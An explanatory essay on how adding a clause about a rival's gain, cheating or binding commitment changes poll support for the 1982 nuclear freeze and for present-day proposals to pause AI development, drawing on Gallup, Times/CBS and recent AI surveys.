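# How mentioning a rival changes poll support for nuclear and AI restraint

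## The parts of a poll question about restraint and a rival

In the early 1980s, American pollsters asked the public about limiting nuclear weapons while a rival, the Soviet Union, was building them too. Today they ask about limiting artificial intelligence (AI), with China as the rival. Restraint here means any policy that halts, slows or limits a technology, such as a nuclear freeze, a pause in AI development or safety rules that delay new systems. Most Americans favoured a nuclear freeze in 1982, and most now say they want AI regulated or slowed. Support can change when a question adds that the rival would gain, and the size of the change depends on the exact claim added.

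### Two proposals and the objection to them

The Freeze was a proposal that the United States and the Soviet Union both stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. Randall Forsberg, who directed a small arms-control institute in Massachusetts, set it out in a 1980 memorandum, "Call to Halt the Nuclear Arms Race". She explained in Time's *Thinking About The Unthinkable* that the goal had to be "simple, effective and bilateral in order to involve people". In March 1982 Senators Edward Kennedy and Mark Hatfield introduced a resolution calling for a freeze followed by cuts in weapons. Its main premise, according to the National Academies' *The Nuclear Freeze*, was that the two arsenals were roughly equal, so both sides could safely stop where they stood.

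The Reagan administration rejected that premise. Reagan told reporters that month that the Soviet Union had "a definite margin of superiority" (Reagan Library, 1982). On that view, a freeze would lock the United States into second place. He backed a competing resolution that would impose a freeze only after both sides had cut their forces to equal levels. In *Nuclear Freeze*, a briefing for Congress, Lowenthal and Freedman (1982) traced the difference between the two resolutions to a disagreement about who was ahead. They could not settle it because the United States had more warheads and more accurate land-based missiles, while the Soviet Union had more launchers and could lift heavier payloads.

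AI restraint has no founding text like Forsberg's. In polls it can mean anything from compulsory safety tests to a ban on training more powerful systems, and a question can cover American law alone without mentioning what other countries would do. The usual objection is that China would take the lead. House Speaker Mike Johnson ruled out a moratorium in September 2026 "because then we will lose our edge to China" (Reuters, 2026, *Johnson says no moratorium on AI, would give China competitive edge*). David Sacks, formerly the White House "AI czar", had put the American lead at six to nine months and warned that the country could lose it through overregulation (Moriarty, 2026, *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China*).

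Technology companies used the argument well before that. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, collected examples from disputes over antitrust and privacy law, including Mark Zuckerberg's notes for a 2018 congressional hearing, which contained the line "break up strengthens Chinese companies". In its proposals to the White House for a national AI plan, OpenAI (2025), the maker of ChatGPT, warned that too much regulation could hold back American AI and benefit China, according to McKay's summary in *OpenAI Pushes for 'Freedom to Innovate' in U.S. AI Action Plan*. By September 2026, however, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were asking for a slowdown, and President Trump turned them down, citing the American lead over China, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*.

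The objections to the nuclear Freeze and to an AI pause both hold that the rival would gain, but for different reasons. The Freeze would have stopped both countries, and critics such as Reagan argued that the Soviets would gain because the two sides would stop at unequal levels. The objection to a purely American AI pause is that China would gain by carrying on while American companies stopped. A promise that the rival will stop too therefore answers much of the objection about China, but it didn't answer Reagan's, because the Freeze already included that promise.

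### Four kinds of rival clause

A baseline question asks about restraint without mentioning a rival's gain or bad faith. A rival clause consists of words added to a question, or to a message that people read before the question, that bring in a competing country. Such a clause can

- (a) name the rival,
- (b) state that restraint lets the rival gain,
- (c) state that the rival will cheat, or
- (d) state that the restraint binds the rival too.

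The baseline question, invented for this example, is "Do you support or oppose a law that would stop American companies from training more powerful AI systems for two years?" Each of the other four versions adds one sentence before it.

| Version | Sentence added before the question |
|---|---|
| Baseline | None |
| (a) Naming clause | "The United States and China are both developing advanced AI." |
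| (b) Gain clause | "Suppose that China would take the lead in AI if American companies stopped." |
| (c) Cheating clause | "China would promise to stop as well, but would go on in secret." |
| (d) Binding clause | "A treaty would make China stop for the same two years." |

The baseline version measures support for the law given whatever respondents already have in mind, which may well include China. Someone who has heard Johnson's argument on the news and agrees with it will probably oppose the law without any prompting. So the baseline doesn't measure how much support the law would have if there were no rival.

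The naming clause mentions China without making an argument or a forecast, so adding it to the question measures how a reminder alone affects support for the law. If support doesn't change, China may matter little to people's views on the law, or they may have already been thinking about China. We can't tell which from their answers.

The gain clause makes the question conditional, so respondents can answer it without believing the stated assumption. If support collapsed, that would show that many people would reject the law if it meant losing the American lead, but not that they expect it to. A pollster could also drop the "suppose" and write that the law will put China ahead, but the question would then present one side's forecast as a fact. The forecast is open to dispute, as the claim of Soviet superiority was in 1982. It depends partly on whether China would restrain its own companies.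 The AI Now Institute cites a growing body of Chinese data-protection law to dispute the picture of China as a country without regulation, and Garekar (2026), in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, notes that China is pursuing AI governance of its own.

A trade-off question resembles the gain version, but it makes respondents choose between restraint and another aim, such as between safety rules and staying ahead of China. Because respondents don't answer "support" or "oppose", subtracting the result from the baseline figure is meaningless.

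A country can only cheat on a promise, so the cheating clause has to add an agreement to the baseline question and then say that China will break it. If support differs from the baseline, either change could be responsible. A better comparison is with the binding version, in which China stops as promised, because the gap between those two figures shows how much support depends on China keeping its word. Opponents of the Freeze argued both that the Soviets would gain and that they would cheat. The abstract of *Nuclear freeze: myths and realities*, a paper critical of the Freeze, calls Soviet compliance doubtful and says opponents must make clear to the public that the Soviets would benefit.

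The binding clause changes the policy itself, from a halt in one country to a halt in two. A respondent can therefore oppose the American law and support the treaty without changing her mind. Politicians also separate the two, though not always in the way a pollster might expect. Reuters reported that Johnson rejected a transnational agency to regulate AI but expected Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, to "make commitments to one another".

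The Freeze proposal included the binding clause from the start. New Jersey's 1982 ballot question, which Macmillan's *The Nuclear Freeze Movement* reprints, asked voters whether they supported "a mutual, verifiable halt" by both countries. The 74 percent support that the National Academies cite from an April 1982 AP/NBC poll was also for a bilateral, verifiable freeze. A baseline question about the Freeze therefore names the rival and binds it, whereas a baseline question about AI may do neither. Because the baseline wordings differ, a larger fall in support in one case after adding the same gain clause to both does not necessarily mean that the public feared that rival more.

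Real poll questions are also messier than the invented versions. The New Jersey question went on to ask whether the money saved should go to human needs and tax reduction, so some people may have voted yes for the savings. The word "verifiable" adds an assurance that "mutual" lacks, which is that each country could catch the other cheating. Lowenthal and Freedman were less sure. They thought the United States could monitor the deployment of weapons fairly easily, but that production was hard to monitor and the Soviet Union had often resisted inspections on its own soil. People who said yes to a verifiable freeze were therefore approving a treaty that negotiators might not have been able to secure.

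### Three kinds of evidence

Suppose that 60 percent of respondents support the invented law in its baseline version and 48 percent support it with the gain clause. Support is 12 percentage points lower with the clause, a fall of 20 percent from the baseline. The conclusions we can draw from this difference depend on how the pollster obtained it.

One way to compare the two wordings is to ask everyone both questions in a single poll. The same people then answer on the same day, so neither a news event nor a different mix of respondents can explain the gap. The pollster can also count how many people changed their answers in each direction. A fall of 12 points might consist of 15 percent who drop their support and 3 percent who take it up. However, people hear the second question after they have answered the first. Some will stick to their earlier answer to avoid looking inconsistent, which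 makes the gap understate the clause's effect. Others may take the second question as a hint that they had overlooked something important, which makes the gap overstate it. The comparison therefore shows that people answer differently when the gain clause follows the baseline, but not how they would have answered the second question without hearing the first.

Comparing questions from different polls gives weaker evidence. If one firm asks the baseline question in March and another asks the gain version in October, an AI accident or a summit with China may have changed opinion in between. The firms may also recruit respondents differently, and only one may offer "not sure" as an answer, which alone can move support by several points. A single comparison therefore shows very little about the clause's effect. If the gain version consistently gets less support across many firms and years, differences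 in timing and method are less likely to explain the whole gap, but the pattern is still only suggestive. Separate polls are much better for showing change over time, provided the wording stays the same.

Random assignment deals with both problems. In a split-sample experiment, each respondent hears one randomly chosen wording, so half the sample hears the baseline question and the other half hears the gain version. The two halves should be alike in party, age and everything else, apart from chance differences, so a difference in their answers can be put down to the wording. In a message experiment, people read a randomly chosen article or speech, and then they all answer the same question. In either design, the treatment effect is the difference in average answers between those who got the added wording or message and those who did not, here a fall of 12 points.

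If the longer version names China, predicts a Chinese lead and mentions the military, an experiment with random assignment can measure the combined effect of these additions but not the effect of each one. The average change in support can also hide people moving in opposite directions. The result doesn't show how long the effect lasts, or what happens in a real debate, where supporters of the law answer back.

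There remains the luck of the draw. Sampling error is the gap between a poll's figure and the true figure for the population that arises because the pollster reached only some of the people. If exactly half of all adults support the law, a random sample of 1,000 will seldom contain exactly 500 supporters, but in about 95 of every 100 such samples the share will fall within 3 points of 50 percent. That range is the margin of error. For a share p among n people, it is

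1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n).

If the 1,000 people are split into two halves of 500, each half has a margin of a little over 4 points. The difference between the halves has a margin of about 6 points, because chance errors in the two halves can go in opposite directions. A measured fall of 12 points therefore suggests a true effect of between about 6 and 18 points. A measured fall of 4 points could easily be due to chance. To bring the margin on the difference down to 4 points, the pollster would need about 1,200 people in each half.

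The margin of error on a change in support is smaller when the same people answer both questions. If 150 of 1,000 respondents support restraint only in the first question and 30 only in the second, support falls by 12 points, with a margin of about 2.5 points. But that margin accounts only for chance in sampling. A larger sample does not remove the first question's influence on answers to the second, or correct for an unrepresentative sample.

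## Telling respondents that the Soviets would come out ahead

In a New York Times/CBS News poll in the spring of 1982, 72 percent of Americans supported freezing the American and Soviet nuclear arsenals at their present levels, but only 30 percent would support a freeze that allowed the Soviets an advantage in nuclear strength (The Christian Science Monitor, *US public yes on freeze, no on Soviet advantage*, June 1982).

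The Monitor's news item paraphrases both questions. It doesn't specify how large an advantage the interviewers described, or whether they asked everyone the second question or only people who had backed the freeze in the first. The interviews almost certainly took place in May, because the archive record of the 1982 CBS News/New York Times surveys mentions questions on the freeze movement only in that month. Interviewers dialled random telephone numbers and spoke to one person in each household. The record gives no sample size, but Smith's *American Attitudes Toward the Soviet Union and Communism* puts the typical sample in the polls he collected, including those by CBS and the Times, at about 1,500. With that many people, each percentage has a margin of error of about 2.5 points, so chance could explain very little of a 42-point gap.

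### How many supporters dropped out

If everyone answered both questions, and anyone who would accept a freeze at a disadvantage would also accept one without it, then the 30 percent all belong to the 72 percent. In that case, 42 of every 72 supporters, or 58 percent, drop out when the Soviets gain. The second assumption is reasonable, since few people can have opposed the plain freeze but supported one that gave the Soviets an advantage. If some respondents did answer that way, perhaps because they misheard, then more than 58 percent of the original supporters dropped out.

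The loss is greater if the pollsters asked only supporters the second question, making the 30 percent a share of that group. In that case, 30 percent of the 72 percent, or about 22 percent of all respondents, still backed the freeze, and seven in ten supporters dropped out. On either reading, most supporters would not have backed the freeze on those terms, though some may have switched to "not sure" rather than to opposition.

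Gallup's figures suggest that most of them did become opponents. Andrew Kohut, the firm's president, gave the figures in The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's *Nuclear Freeze Issue* (1982), a television discussion less than a week before the November elections. He said that close to 70 percent of the public supported a mutual, verifiable freeze, but 61 percent would not favour one if it meant that the Soviet Union kept a nuclear advantage. At most 39 percent, then, would still have favoured a freeze. If about a tenth of the sample had no opinion, support would be close to the 30 percent in the Times/CBS poll.

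The Gallup figures also give a minimum for the share of freeze supporters who would have refused a freeze with a Soviet advantage, without assuming anything about how individuals answered. About 30 percent of the public did not support the plain freeze. Even if all of them were among the 61 percent who refused a freeze with a Soviet advantage, the other 31 percent of the public must have supported the plain freeze. At least 31 of every 70 supporters, or 44 percent, would therefore have refused.

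Kohut also cited a Newsweek poll from two weeks earlier, in which the same share, 61 percent, said they were more likely to vote against a candidate who opposed a verifiable, bilateral freeze. Two groups of 61 percent must overlap by at least 22 percent of the public. So at least about a fifth of Americans would have been more likely to vote against a politician for opposing a freeze, but would have refused one themselves if the Soviets kept an advantage.

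That is consistent. John Rousselot, a California Republican, had voted against the freeze resolution in August, and a pro-freeze group was trying to unseat him for it. He said on the same programme that he would favour a freeze based on "parity, true equality", with monitoring. Many of the voters who disliked his record would have accepted his condition about equality, but they could still disagree with him about whether the Freeze already met it.

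### What the comparison leaves open

Respondents in the Times/CBS poll seem to have heard the plain question first and then the one that mentioned a Soviet advantage. Neither the Monitor nor Kohut describes a split-sample experiment. The first answer may have influenced the second, so the true effect of the added clause could be larger or smaller than 42 points. But an order effect would have to be enormous to produce the whole gap, and Gallup found much the same pattern some months later.

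I think the vagueness of the word "advantage" is a bigger problem.

Caspar Weinberger, the defense secretary, was saying on television that a freeze at that point would invite a nuclear attack. A respondent who had his warning in mind was rejecting a freeze that would lead to disaster, while one who pictured the Soviets with a few hundred extra warheads was rejecting a freeze with a much milder outcome. Both kinds of respondent count equally in the 42 points. A pollster could separate them by telling randomly assigned groups about Soviet advantages of different sizes, from slightly more missiles to enough to win a war, and seeing how large the advantage must be before support collapses.

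### How many thought the Soviets were already ahead

The effect of the clause also depends on what respondents already believed. Smith collected polls from the spring of 1982 in which CBS and the Times, the Roper Organization, and NBC and the Associated Press (AP) asked whether the United States was ahead of the Soviet Union, about equal or behind.

| Poll | Kind of strength | US ahead | About equal | US behind | No opinion |
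|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NBC/AP, March 1982 | Military | 14% | 38% | 38% | 10% |
| Roper, April 1982 | Nuclear | 12% | 32% | 41% | 15% |
| CBS/Times, May 1982 | Nuclear | 9% | 33% | 47% | 11% |

Few Americans thought their country was ahead in nuclear arms, but fewer than half thought it was behind. That belief had spread before Reagan took office. In Roper's polls, the share who thought the United States was behind rose from 28 percent in November 1977 to 43 percent in the autumn of 1980. It was 41 percent in October 1981 and again in April 1982, just after Reagan told reporters that the Soviets had a margin of superiority, so his claim does not seem to have persuaded many people in its first weeks.

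Respondents were less pessimistic about military strength in general, and their pessimism had been declining. In NBC and AP polls, the share who said Russia was stronger reached 58 percent in one 1980 poll, then fell to 38 percent. By the end of 1982, more people thought the two countries were about equal militarily than thought either was ahead, according to the Chicago Council on Global Affairs' *1982 Chicago Council Survey*. Gallup interviewed 1,547 adults in person for that survey.

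The CBS/Times question on nuclear strength is the most useful here because it very probably comes from the same interviews as the freeze questions. For the 47 percent who thought the United States was behind, a freeze at present levels would have kept it behind. Yet 72 percent of the sample supported such a freeze, so at least 19 percent of respondents must have supported it while believing that the Soviets had the stronger nuclear force. Some of them may never have connected the two views. Others may have decided that a gap mattered little when each side could destroy the other, or that a freeze would at least stop the gap from growing.

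Another 42 percent thought the United States was equal or ahead. The gain clause described a freeze quite unlike the one they expected, and they could oppose that version without changing their minds about the Freeze as they understood it.

We can't tell from the totals which of these groups the dropouts came from. All 42 points could have come from people who thought the United States was behind, or none of them could have. Someone could settle this by tabulating the replies to the freeze questions against the reply on nuclear strength in the archived file of individual answers.

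Even that table would not show exactly who believed the premise, because being behind today is different from losing ground under a freeze. Lowenthal and Freedman noted that the Soviets had modernised their forces more recently, so American weapons would suffer more from age if both sides stopped replacing them. A freeze would also have suspended at least three of the five parts of Reagan's modernisation programme: bombers, the new MX missile and submarines. So someone who thought the two sides were equal in 1982 could still expect the Soviets to gain from a freeze, while someone who thought the United States was behind could expect the United States to gain if they believed the Soviets would build faster without one.

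An earlier CBS/Times question offers a comparison for the 30 percent. In February 1981, 52 percent of respondents wanted the United States to be militarily superior to the Soviet Union and 39 percent wanted it to be about equal. Only 4 percent said it didn't need to be as strong. The comparison is rough, because the question covered all military strength and Americans had become less keen on extra defence spending by 1982. Still, it suggests that many more people would accept a Soviet nuclear advantage to get a freeze than would have chosen that advantage for its own sake.

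### The argument over the 1982 referendums

In November 1982, freeze proposals won 25 of the 28 state and local ballots that Lowenthal and Freedman counted. The day after the vote, the Heritage Foundation, a conservative research institute, published *The Hard Facts the Nuclear Freeze Ignores* (1982), which explained the results in a way that fits the polls on Soviet advantage. Heritage argued that a yes-or-no ballot can't capture voters' reservations, and that many people had used it to express a general hope for less nuclear danger. The same public, Heritage wrote, had for two decades opposed any arms agreement that would leave the United States inferior.

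The second half of that argument has good support. Majorities in both the Times/CBS and Gallup polls were unwilling to accept a freeze with a Soviet advantage. Smith, who had no stake in the campaign, also concluded that the public supported arms reduction in principle but required any cuts to be equitable and verifiable.

The first half is weaker, because voters were responding to more than a general hope. California's measure, which Heritage itself quotes, called for both countries to halt testing, production and deployment in a way that each could check. It did not mention the balance of forces, so we can't tell from the result whether voters thought the two sides were equal, or whether they cared.

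A better test is to offer people the policy they would favour if they feared inferiority. The Chicago Council did so, and strong majorities of both the public and a separate sample of leaders preferred a freeze "right now if the Soviets would agree" to one "only after the U.S. builds up its nuclear weapons more". If most supporters had thought an immediate freeze would leave America inferior, and had found that unacceptable, the second option should have done much better. However, the wording was unfavourable to the administration. Reagan was publicly asking for mutual cuts to equal levels before a freeze, which sounds much more attractive than a further American build-up.

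The freeze campaign mainly replied that it had never asked anyone to accept inferiority. Its national executive committee answered Reagan in the spring by pointing to "overall parity" between the arsenals, which it said allowed both sides to stop without either gaining a significant advantage. The committee argued that the planned American build-up would upset the balance and give the Soviets a reason to build more. The Texas Observer (1982), which printed the statement, added that the Pentagon's own annual report for fiscal 1982 called the two countries roughly equal in strategic nuclear power.

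Heritage denied that such a balance existed. It counted three new or significantly upgraded American strategic missiles since 1971 and at least nineteen Soviet ones. Those counts show which side had introduced new models faster, not which had the stronger arsenal in 1982.

The Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Weapons Freeze Movement* reprints two interviews from that April in which each side chose its own measure of the nuclear balance. Senator Hatfield, the Republican co-sponsor of the freeze resolution, said that the United States had over 9,000 warheads to the Soviets' 7,000 and that American warheads were far more accurate. Richard Burt of the State Department pointed to Europe, where the Soviets had 600 intermediate-range missiles and the United States had no equivalent. When asked about the American lead in warheads, Burt replied that there were many ways to measure the balance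 and that the Soviets were ahead by most of them.

Hatfield also called nuclear superiority a meaningless term when each side could destroy the other several times over. Campaigners in California made the same argument in a television advertisement. The actor Lee Remick said that Americans feared Russian superiority, and Martin Sheen replied that the Russians feared American superiority and that each country had enough bombs to destroy the other many times over. Anyone persuaded by this could support a freeze even if the Soviets had an advantage, and some of the 30 percent may have reasoned that way.

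The two replies lead to different objections to the gain clause. If the arsenals were equal, the clause described a freeze nobody was proposing. If superiority was meaningless, the clause made a difference in numbers sound more important than it was. Opponents could answer that the plain question was also biased, because "present levels" sounds fair to anyone who assumes those levels are equal.

### The same complaint about SALT II

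Conservatives had made that complaint about an earlier arms agreement. SALT II, which the two countries signed in June 1979, would have limited each to 2,250 long-range missiles and bombers. During the negotiations, the pollster Louis Harris reported that Americans favoured a new SALT agreement by 75 to 12 percent. His interviewers had explained that it would limit how many nuclear warheads and missiles the two countries could deploy.

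Phyllis Schlafly, a conservative activist, objected that this explanation left out what the Soviets would gain. She wrote that the treaty would not limit the size or power of missiles, so Soviet missiles could carry up to six times the payload of American ones and have up to 50 times the explosive power. She thought Harris had won his majority by describing the agreement in flattering terms.

Schlafly had a point that the explanation gave the purpose of the treaty and none of its drawbacks. But the facts she wanted to add were also one-sided. Mentioning the larger Soviet missiles without the American lead in warheads would have tilted the answers against the treaty. She went further with another Harris question, which found that Americans favoured, by 74 to 17 percent, an agreement to end all nuclear testing. She proposed asking instead about an agreement that stopped American tests but permitted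 Soviet ones. She justified the change by accusing the Soviets of breaking an earlier test ban, but her version would have measured opinion of a different agreement, one that plainly favoured the Soviets.

Other polls suggest that Harris's general description made the treaty look more popular than it was. In September 1979, 62 percent of Americans told NBC and AP that they favoured a new agreement with Russia to limit nuclear weapons, and 30 percent opposed one. That same month, Roper described the signed treaty and asked whether the Senate should vote for it. Thirty percent said yes, 39 percent said no, and the rest were undecided or torn.

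A gain clause can't explain the difference, however, because Roper's question didn't contain one. It gave the limit of 2,250, which was the same for both countries, and mentioned that the treaty was controversial. People were also judging a real document after months of argument. When Roper asked almost the same question in the autumn of 1978, before the signing, 42 percent supported the treaty and 20 percent opposed it. Smith attributes the reversal to publicity about opposition in the Senate and to the dispute over a Soviet combat brigade in Cuba.

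Schlafly later used the argument against the Freeze, writing in *Fallacies of the Freeze People* that Soviet land-based missiles were more numerous and more modern than American ones and had four times the throw weight. The Times/CBS poll came close to the test she had wanted for SALT, and support did collapse when the question included a Soviet advantage. But the pollsters asked respondents to suppose that the Soviets had an advantage, while Schlafly wanted pollsters to state it as fact.

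## Telling respondents that the rival will cheat, or will be bound and checked

People who thought the two arsenals were equal could still oppose the Freeze if they expected the Soviets to keep building in secret. Pollsters can strengthen that expectation by telling respondents that the Soviets would cheat, or weaken it by saying that both countries would stop and could check on each other.

### Supporters who distrusted the Soviets

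In late October 1982, 60 percent of Americans did not trust the Soviets to keep their side of the bargain, according to Gallup figures Andrew Kohut gave on The MacNeil/Lehrer Report. This doesn't show how many would have supported a freeze if they had thought about cheating, because respondents had only said what they expected the Soviets to do. To measure the effect of a cheating clause, a pollster would have to ask something like "Would you favour a freeze if the Soviets could break it without being caught?" Kohut gave no result for a question of that kind.

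His figures do show that distrust of the Soviets was common among the Freeze's supporters. Close to 70 percent of the public favoured a bilateral, verifiable freeze. Even if everyone who did not favour it distrusted the Soviets, another 30 percent of the public must have distrusted them and supported the freeze anyway, which is at least three in every seven supporters.

People can reasonably want a treaty with a country they distrust, provided they can check on it. The campaign for California's freeze measure relied on this. In one of its television advertisements, the actor Judd Hirsch promised "No trusting; no guesswork" and said there would be no deal without a way to check on the Russians. Another pro-freeze group, in a commercial attacking Republican members of Congress, described a freeze with "strict safeguards against cheating".

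Congressman Rousselot told the same programme that the Soviets had committed 17 or 18 major violations of SALT I, the 1972 arms agreement. He also misquoted Kohut as finding that 61 percent of Americans said a freeze must be verifiable. Kohut's two 61 percent figures concerned a Soviet advantage and candidates who opposed the freeze, and neither measures how many people would have rejected a freeze without verification.

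Kohut said that verification was extremely important to the public. He was probably right, but he inferred this from the distrust and didn't cite a comparison of two wordings. Different polls suggest that the word "verifiable" may not have added much support. The National Academies report 74 percent support for a bilateral, verifiable freeze in April 1982, while the Times/CBS poll found 72 percent for a freeze on both arsenals, which The Christian Science Monitor described without mentioning verification. That comparison is weak because the Monitor only paraphrased the question. Many respondents may also have assumed that any treaty with the Soviets would include inspections, whether or not the question said "verifiable".

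Other surveys also found hostility to the Soviet Union alongside support for agreements with it. In the autumn of 1982, the Chicago Council on Global Affairs had people rate 24 countries on a "feeling thermometer". The Soviet Union came last, eight degrees lower than in 1978, yet three-quarters of the same public favoured arms-control agreements with it.

The pattern lasted into the Gorbachev years. Schlafly's *Public Opinion About Arms Control* reported a poll released by the Committee on the Present Danger, a hawkish lobby group. Two-thirds of Americans believed that the Soviets were violating their arms-control commitments, and 72 percent supported eliminating medium-range missiles in Europe, so at least 38 percent held both views. Support collapsed only when the question said that the agreement would leave the Soviets with a nuclear advantage, which 83 percent opposed. Because that was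 a gain clause, the result doesn't show how a clause about cheating would have affected support.

### A freeze for both countries and a freeze for one

The Chicago Council survey also shows that most people made American restraint depend on Soviet restraint. Interviewers asked about a mutual, verifiable freeze and offered three positions. Over half of the public, and four-fifths of the separate sample of leaders, said the United States should stop building nuclear weapons if the Soviets also agreed to stop. Only minorities wanted to stop even if the Soviets did not, or to keep building regardless of what the Soviets did.

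Gallup measured the difference in May 1983, when it interviewed 1,540 adults in person for the National Association of Evangelicals. The association had taken no position on the Freeze and wanted to know what evangelical Protestants thought. Gallup counted people as evangelicals if they said they were born again, believed the Bible to be God's inspired word and had urged others to believe in Christ. About 17 percent of the sample, or roughly 260 people, qualified.

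Interviewers asked about an agreement between the two countries for "an immediate, verifiable freeze on the testing, production, and deployment of nuclear weapons". Christianity Today's *Evangelicals Are of Two Minds on Nuclear Weapons Issues* reports that 60 percent of evangelicals favoured it and 18 percent opposed it. Among everyone else, 75 percent were in favour and 16 percent against. Weighting the two groups by size gives about 72 percent support overall, very close to Gallup's figure from the year before.

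The 15-point gap in support for the Freeze between evangelicals and others came mostly from people without an opinion, who made up 22 percent of evangelicals and 9 percent of the rest. Leaving them out raises support to 77 percent among evangelicals and 82 percent among others. Only about 200 evangelicals then remain, so chance could account for the five-point difference.

Support was far lower for a unilateral freeze, in which the United States would stop alone. Among evangelicals, 15 percent favoured one, 45 points fewer than favoured a bilateral freeze. Among the general public, 22 percent did, about 50 points fewer. If everyone who would accept a unilateral freeze would also accept a bilateral one, three in four evangelical supporters of a bilateral freeze, and roughly seven in ten supporters among the public, did not favour a freeze that left the Soviets unbound.

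Several things changed at once between those two questions. The Soviets no longer had to stop, there was nothing left to verify, and respondents could expect the Soviets to pull ahead. The 50-point difference therefore includes much of the effect of a gain clause, and the comparison can't show how much "bilateral" and "verifiable" each contributed. Separating those two effects would require a third question, about a freeze that both countries promised but neither could verify.

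The unilateral figure is still a rough guide to how a strong cheating clause might affect support. If the Soviets signed a freeze and then secretly ignored all of it, the United States would in practice be freezing alone, which 22 percent of the public said they would accept. Support might be even lower with a cheating clause, because a government that has been deceived may find out too late to change course, unlike one that knows it is acting alone and can watch the other side. Support might be higher if people pictured a few hidden missiles that made no difference to the balance. A cheating clause therefore has the same weakness as the phrase "an advantage in nuclear strength", because respondents have to decide for themselves how much cheating to imagine.

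### Support for a treaty that few expected

Most supporters of a verifiable freeze in the 1983 poll doubted that the Soviets would accept inspection. Seventy-six percent of evangelicals, and a similar share of the general public, did not believe that the Soviets would agree to on-site inspection of their nuclear weapons. Christianity Today called such inspection essential to a verifiable freeze. At least 36 percent of evangelicals must have both favoured a verifiable freeze and held this doubt, which is at least six in ten evangelical supporters. Among supporters in the general public, the share must have been about two-thirds or more.

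Jim Bell, a Gallup consultant who analysed the results for the association, concluded that people tended to treat the freeze question as hypothetical. He took evangelicals to mean that a freeze with inspections would be wonderful but "realistically it can't be expected". This would explain why 41 percent of them approved of Reagan's handling of nuclear arms and only 26 percent disapproved, even though he opposed the Freeze.

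Bell's interpretation fits the numbers, but he may not have been neutral. Papers in the Reagan Library list a James S. Bell Jr., former director of the Gallup Religion Poll, with Leonard Holihan, the chairman of a "Counter Freeze Committee". A letter of March 1983 in the same papers congratulates Holihan, care of "Jim Bell", on his part in stopping the freeze movement in the House of Representatives. The name and the link to Gallup make it likely that this was the same Bell, though the papers don't prove it.

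But I don't think it follows that the 60 percent was meaningless. A person can want the government to offer the Soviets a verifiable freeze and also expect them to refuse. If they refused, there would be no treaty, and the United States would have lost little by asking. The California measure that the Heritage Foundation quotes was this kind of request. It had the state's governor urge the US government to propose the freeze to the Soviets. Someone who read the poll question the same way and had doubts about Soviet inspectors would have reason to insist on verification, but not to answer "oppose".

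The figure becomes a problem when politicians use it to support a different policy. Approval of a freeze with inspections is poor evidence of whether people would accept a treaty with weaker checks, which any real negotiation was likely to produce. The public's pessimism about inspections was also partly wrong. In December 1987 Reagan and Gorbachev signed a treaty that eliminated medium-range missiles and allowed each country to inspect the other's missile sites. That treaty was much narrower than the Freeze, but four and a half years earlier three-quarters of Americans had doubted that the Soviets would accept any inspection.

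### What a pollster assumes by writing "verifiable"

One of the main disputes of the campaign was whether anyone could verify a freeze. The Kennedy-Hatfield resolution left the matter to negotiators, who were to "decide when and how" to achieve a mutual and verifiable freeze. A poll question about a verifiable freeze asks people to judge a treaty as if the negotiators had already solved this problem.

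Part of the dispute was technical. According to the National Academies, supporters of the Freeze argued that a complete halt would be easier to monitor than a partial one. Inspectors enforcing a limit on numbers have to count missiles and argue over definitions, while under a halt any new missile leaving a factory is a violation. Building a weapon also involves many steps that outsiders can notice, such as producing nuclear material in large plants that American intelligence already watched, making support equipment and training crews. The Reagan administration replied that verifying a halt in weapons production would be unmanageable, and that even very intrusive inspections would give little confidence that the Soviets had stopped making warheads. Aircraft and cruise missiles that could carry either nuclear or conventional weapons were also a problem, because a permitted conventional version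 might look just like a banned nuclear one.

People also disagreed about what verification the Soviets would accept. In a 1982 statement held at the Reagan Library, the Citizens' Committee for Peace with Freedom, which opposed the Freeze, said that meaningful verification was impossible without on-site inspection and that the Soviets continued to reject it. In October 1983 the Soviet Union proposed its own freeze to the United Nations, with "effective verification". This meant chiefly each country's own satellites and other surveillance, along with an existing US-Soviet commission, and "additional cooperative measures" if necessary. Supporters of the Freeze pointed out that the Soviets had recently let international inspectors into some of their civilian nuclear power programme. Some American arms-control experts who had thought earlier treaties verifiable still had doubts about verifying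 a freeze, because they expected both governments to find the necessary inspections too intrusive.

People who agreed on the chance of catching a violation could still disagree about how much certainty they needed. Supporters of a freeze argued that a few hidden warheads would bring no military advantage, because the United States and the Soviet Union each had 20,000 to 30,000. The administration demanded a higher standard of proof than earlier governments had. It argued that the United States, as an open society, would keep to a freeze, while nobody could be sure that the Soviets were doing the same.

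A respondent who says yes to a "verifiable" freeze accepts, for that one question, that the technical problems are solved, that the Soviets will cooperate and that the remaining risk is small enough. She can say yes whether she thinks verification is easy or impossible in practice. The 70 percent is therefore good evidence of how many people would want the treaty that freeze supporters described, but it doesn't measure how many thought such a treaty was achievable.

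Low support on a question with a cheating clause would depend just as much on the question's premise. If interviewers said that the Soviets could cheat without being caught, even people confident in American satellites would have to answer as if the satellites had failed. Schlafly's question about a one-sided test ban, in *Public Opinion Poll on SALT II*, went further and left no uncertainty about Soviet behaviour. Opponents could not fairly cite the answers to such questions as evidence that the public rejected the Freeze, any more than supporters could cite the 70 percent as evidence that the public thought it workable.

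Asking both kinds of question would still be informative. If 70 percent support a freeze with reliable checks and 20 percent support one that the Soviets secretly break, then about half the public would decide according to how well they think the checks would work. If those figures were 70 and 60 percent, arguments about the checks would change few minds. Gallup's bilateral and unilateral figures suggest that the 1983 public was much closer to the first example, though they don't isolate the effect of cheating.

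### AI polls that leave open who would stop

Pollsters who ask about an AI pause often don't say which countries it would cover. In Verasight's *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support* (2025), 67 percent of 1,509 American adults surveyed in the summer of 2025 favoured temporarily pausing work on AI systems "that can outperform humans at most tasks" until regulation was stronger. Sixteen percent were opposed and 17 percent were not sure. The question mentioned that some experts had proposed the pause, but it did not name a country or specify who would enforce it. Supporters of the pause could therefore include people who pictured an American law and people who pictured a worldwide halt.

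The same ambiguity affects a result from the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI. In its *Americans want regulation or prohibition of superhuman AI*, 64 percent of respondents said that developers should not build superhuman AI until it is proven safe and controllable, or should never build it. These respondents may well want the same rule for Chinese developers, but the result doesn't show what they would want the United States to do if China refused.

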